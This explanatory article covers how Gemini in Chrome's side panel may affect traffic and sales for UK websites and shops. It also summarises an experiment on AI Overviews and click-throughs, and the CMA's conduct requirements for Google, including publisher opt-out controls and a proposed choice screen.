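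Many review sites also earn a commission when a reader follows their link to a shop and buys something. If Gemini tells the reader which machine won, they may go straight to a shop, and the site earns no commission. The site may also lose a second page view, because a reader who would have opened its guide to quiet machines can ask Gemini about noise instead.

The loss isn't certain. Some readers would have quickly given up on the long review anyway, and a good summary might persuade a few of them to read it. People could already skip to the verdict before Gemini existed. The effect is probably largest for pages that bury one short answer in a lot of text, and smallest for pages people read for pleasure.

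A site can also lose a visit entirely. If the reader asks which other machines are worth considering, Gemini may answer with information from elsewhere, and the reader may never open the sites a search would have led them to. The side panel then replaces a search, so the research on Google Search becomes more relevant.

### What can a shop see?

A picture in Google's November guide shows the same thing happening to a shop. The user is looking at a sleeping bag and asks for a summary of the reviews. According to Rijo, the panel also suggests questions about the bag's features, weight and filling, while the page's "Additional Details" section is unopened. The guide came out 15 days before Black Friday but didn't mention the sales.

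The shop can see that someone opened the page, how long they stayed, how far they scrolled and whether they put the bag in the basket. It almost certainly can't see the question or Gemini's answer, because those pass between the browser and Google.

Shops learn a lot from customers' questions. If fifty people ask a shop's chatbot how much a sleeping bag weighs, the shop knows to put the weight at the top of the page. If they ask Gemini instead, Google receives the questions and the shop sees fifty ordinary visits. The shop also can't correct Gemini's wrong answers. A customer might return the bag because Gemini misreported its temperature rating, and the shop would probably blame its own description.

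Shops earn money from sales, not from scrolling. A shopper who quickly learns that a bag is filled with down may buy it instead of looking elsewhere. Shops with good products and badly organised pages could gain the most, while shops that rely on showing visitors other products along the way could lose.

### What did the AI Overviews experiment find?

The strongest evidence on lost traffic comes from Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026). They recruited 1,065 desktop Chrome users in the US and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension recorded their browsing and could change Google's results page as it loaded.

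Agarwal and Sen randomly assigned the participants to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode for all their searches. More than 95% of people in the first two groups either noticed no change or weren't sure, so they probably didn't alter their behaviour to suit the researchers.

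The main result compares the first two groups, which together had 770 people and made 70,132 searches. Google produced an AI Overview for about 42% of those searches. The table covers only that 42%, including searches where the extension hid the overview.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search, excluding adverts | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

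These figures, from the April draft, mean that an AI Overview cut clicks by about 38%. PPC Land reported that Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June and put the fall at 39.8%. Their ProMarket summary gives the same figure, along with a 34.5% rise in searches that ended without a click.

For searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the overviews caused the difference. Websites lost visits, but clicks on adverts didn't change measurably, so Google's advertising seems to have been unaffected. People who lost their overviews were just as satisfied with their searches as the control group.

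The 39.8% fall applies only to searches where an overview appears, not to all traffic from Google. Based on the April figures, 100 typical searches would produce about 62 clicks without overviews and 52 with them, a fall of roughly 16%.

Other estimates vary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a result on 8% of visits to results pages with an overview and 15% of visits to those without one. This doesn't establish that overviews caused the difference, because Google may show them for questions that need fewer clicks anyway. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, reported a University of Washington estimate that overviews reduced search referrals to Wikipedia by only about 5%. Google disputes that measure.

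Southern (2026), in *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*, reported that the updated experiment found no measurable difference in time on site or in how often people went straight back to the search page. This doesn't support the idea that the lost clicks were worth little because they came from people who would have left the site at once.

### Why doesn't the result apply to the side panel?

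The 39.8% fall that Agarwal and Sen measured was in clicks through to websites. Someone who asks Gemini about an open page has already reached the site, so that figure doesn't apply to visits to that page. The site could instead lose later activity, such as scrolling, visits to further pages and purchases.

Nearly all the effect came from overviews placed above every link in the results. Overviews lower down made no measurable difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions. Gemini's panel, by contrast, leaves the page in view.

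The AI Mode group more closely resembles people who use the side panel instead of searching. Those who stayed in it clicked through to websites much less than the control group. But many dropped out or found ways round the extension, so Agarwal and Sen treat this result as exploratory.

A similar experiment could test Gemini in Chrome directly by hiding the "Ask Gemini" button from half the participants and comparing how far each group scrolls, how many pages they open and what they buy. Until someone does this, any estimate of the percentage of income that websites lose to the side panel is a guess.

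### Can a website refuse?

UK websites have a new right to keep their content out of some of Google's AI products. That right probably doesn't cover a page that a user shares with Gemini in Chrome.

The CMA imposed the publisher conduct requirement on 3 June 2026. "Publisher" here means anyone who puts content on the web, including shops and bloggers as well as newspapers. The CMA's *Notice Under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their content from AI training and from grounding, in which an AI system uses web pages to write or check a particular answer.

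| Google's use of a site's content | Can the site refuse? |
|---|---|
| Grounding AI Overviews and AI Mode | Yes, for sections of a site from 3 December 2026 and for single pages from 3 March 2027 |
| Grounding the Gemini assistant with pages that Google's search crawler collected | Yes |
| Training AI models on those crawled pages | Yes, but Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already used |
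| Answering questions about a page the user shares with Gemini in Chrome | Probably not |

Gemini is on this list, even though the CMA left it out of Google's designation, because the rule covers content that Google collects for its search engine, wherever Google then uses it. Google collects that content with a crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their pages. Websites can hardly block the crawler, because they need to appear in search results.

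When a user shares a tab, Gemini gets the page from the user's browser, not from the crawler, so the rule probably doesn't apply. The CMA's notice doesn't mention Gemini in Chrome, though. If Gemini uses crawled pages to suggest other shops, the rule probably does apply. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement* tell Google to define the controls by what a service does, not by a list of products.

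A publisher might still be able to argue that Google's use of shared pages breaches the CMA's notice, which forbids Google from getting round a refusal by acquiring the same content "through other sources". Answering one reader's question about an article hardly seems like an attempt to do that. But Google may also use shared page content to improve its services, and training on the article would be harder to defend. The CMA's only example is Google knowingly paying someone else to crawl the site, which doesn't settle whether the rule covers shared pages.

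The rule also requires Google to tell publishers how often their content appears in its AI search features and how many people click through. It doesn't require this for the Gemini assistant, so the sleeping bag seller still wouldn't find out what shoppers asked.

### Is refusing worth it?

A site that opts out of Google's AI features may lose visitors, because AI Overviews also contain links. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, described one site that opted out to measure how much traffic those links brought. Some of the lost traffic may have come back through ordinary search listings, and one site's result is weak evidence about others.

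According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), some publishers said they might feel unable to opt out of AI Overviews because the feature was so prominent. Some respondents wanted faster work on fair terms, including payment. Google argued that controls for single pages would mean constantly re-crawling websites. The CMA saw no evidence of that and kept the page controls, but said it would consider further measures if publishers still weren't getting a fair exchange.

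The CMA didn't give publishers every control they wanted. A site can't appear in AI Overviews while opting out of AI Mode, for example. It also can't opt out of AI training and stay in the Gemini assistant's answers, because one control, Google-Extended, covers both. Google had objected that separate controls would let publishers get traffic from AI answers without contributing to the models that produce them.

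Most of the rule came into force on 3 December 2026. The CMA's August summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), said Google was already releasing some of the controls. There doesn't seem to be a public report yet on whether Google met the deadline.

### Which other rules has the CMA imposed?

In January, the CMA proposed making Google offer a choice of search services in Chrome, but it hadn't imposed this requirement by early November. Press reports can give the impression that it is already in force. For example, The Next Web's *UK regulator imposes new rules on Google search, including an AI-training opt-out* listed choice screens among the CMA's requirements.

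| Rule for Google Search | Status |
|---|---|
| Publisher controls | Imposed on 3 June 2026 |
| Fair ranking | Imposed on 17 June 2026 |
| Data portability | Imposed on 17 June 2026 |
| Choice of search service on Android and in Chrome | Proposed, with a decision expected by the end of the year |

The government's register has three imposed requirements, one more than Wraight counted in November. Under the CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), Google must rank ordinary results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in its AI search features. The CMA's *Google search data portability conduct requirement* (2026) lets people have their search data sent to another company for free. That could help a rival assistant tailor its answers, if people choose to transfer their data.

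The proposed choice screen would have 12 places, some open to AI assistants that qualify. *Google faces 12-slot UK search choice screen open to AI assistants* (Rijo, 2026) reported that people using Chrome on a desktop or iPhone wouldn't be able to skip the screen, and that the plan included a test-drive of at least a week.

It might not change much. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre in Washington, told the CMA that choice screens alone had failed to change market conditions in Europe (KGI, 2026). It cited research in which the EU's screens reduced the market shares of Google Search and Chrome by less than 2%.

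### Does building Gemini into Chrome favour Google?

Chrome has been the most used desktop browser in the UK for years, accounting for more than half of desktop browsing by most estimates. Those estimates predate the launch, so they can't show whether Gemini has attracted anyone to Chrome or kept them there.

People who want an AI assistant in their browser have other options. Microsoft includes Copilot in Edge, which comes with Windows, and Perplexity built its Comet browser around its own assistant. Brave and Opera also have assistants, and Firefox lets people open one of several chatbots in a sidebar. All were available in the UK by the end of 2025, though their functions differ and change often.

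On 10 July, four days before Gemini in Chrome reached the UK, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that OpenAI would close the rival browser on 9 August, less than a year after its launch. OpenAI was cutting side projects and moving Atlas's browsing functions into a new ChatGPT desktop app. It also planned to put some of them in a Chrome extension, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Shutters Its Browser Amidst Major Changes* (2026).

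Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, argued that OpenAI was changing its strategy, not giving up on browsers. That could be partly right, but this could also be partly a defeat by Chrome. Persuading people to change browser is hard even for the company behind ChatGPT, but an extension lets it reach them without asking them to switch.

The case that Google has an unfair advantage rests mostly on how much more easily it can reach Chrome users. It can show "Ask Gemini" to every eligible user, whether or not they asked for it, while OpenAI has to persuade each person to find an extension, install it and let it read their pages. Google also controls Chrome and the store that distributes its extensions, so rivals have to follow the rules of a company they compete with. And if the button leads people to ask more questions, Google gets more material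 to improve Gemini.

The case for Google is that the button saves people work and doesn't lock them in. They have to opt in to use it, they can hide it with two clicks, and ChatGPT's website works as well in Chrome as before. ChatGPT became more popular than Gemini without a major browser of its own, so an assistant can succeed without this kind of placement.

Google seems to have an advantage in reaching people, but there is no evidence yet that UK users have switched assistants because of it. The advantage should matter most for people who haven't chosen an assistant, because someone who already pays for ChatGPT has a reason to install its extension. The CMA's choice screen wouldn't do much to reduce Google's advantage, since it covers the search service and not the side panel. A Chrome user who picked ChatGPT on that screen would presumably still have "Ask Gemini" in the corner of the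 window.
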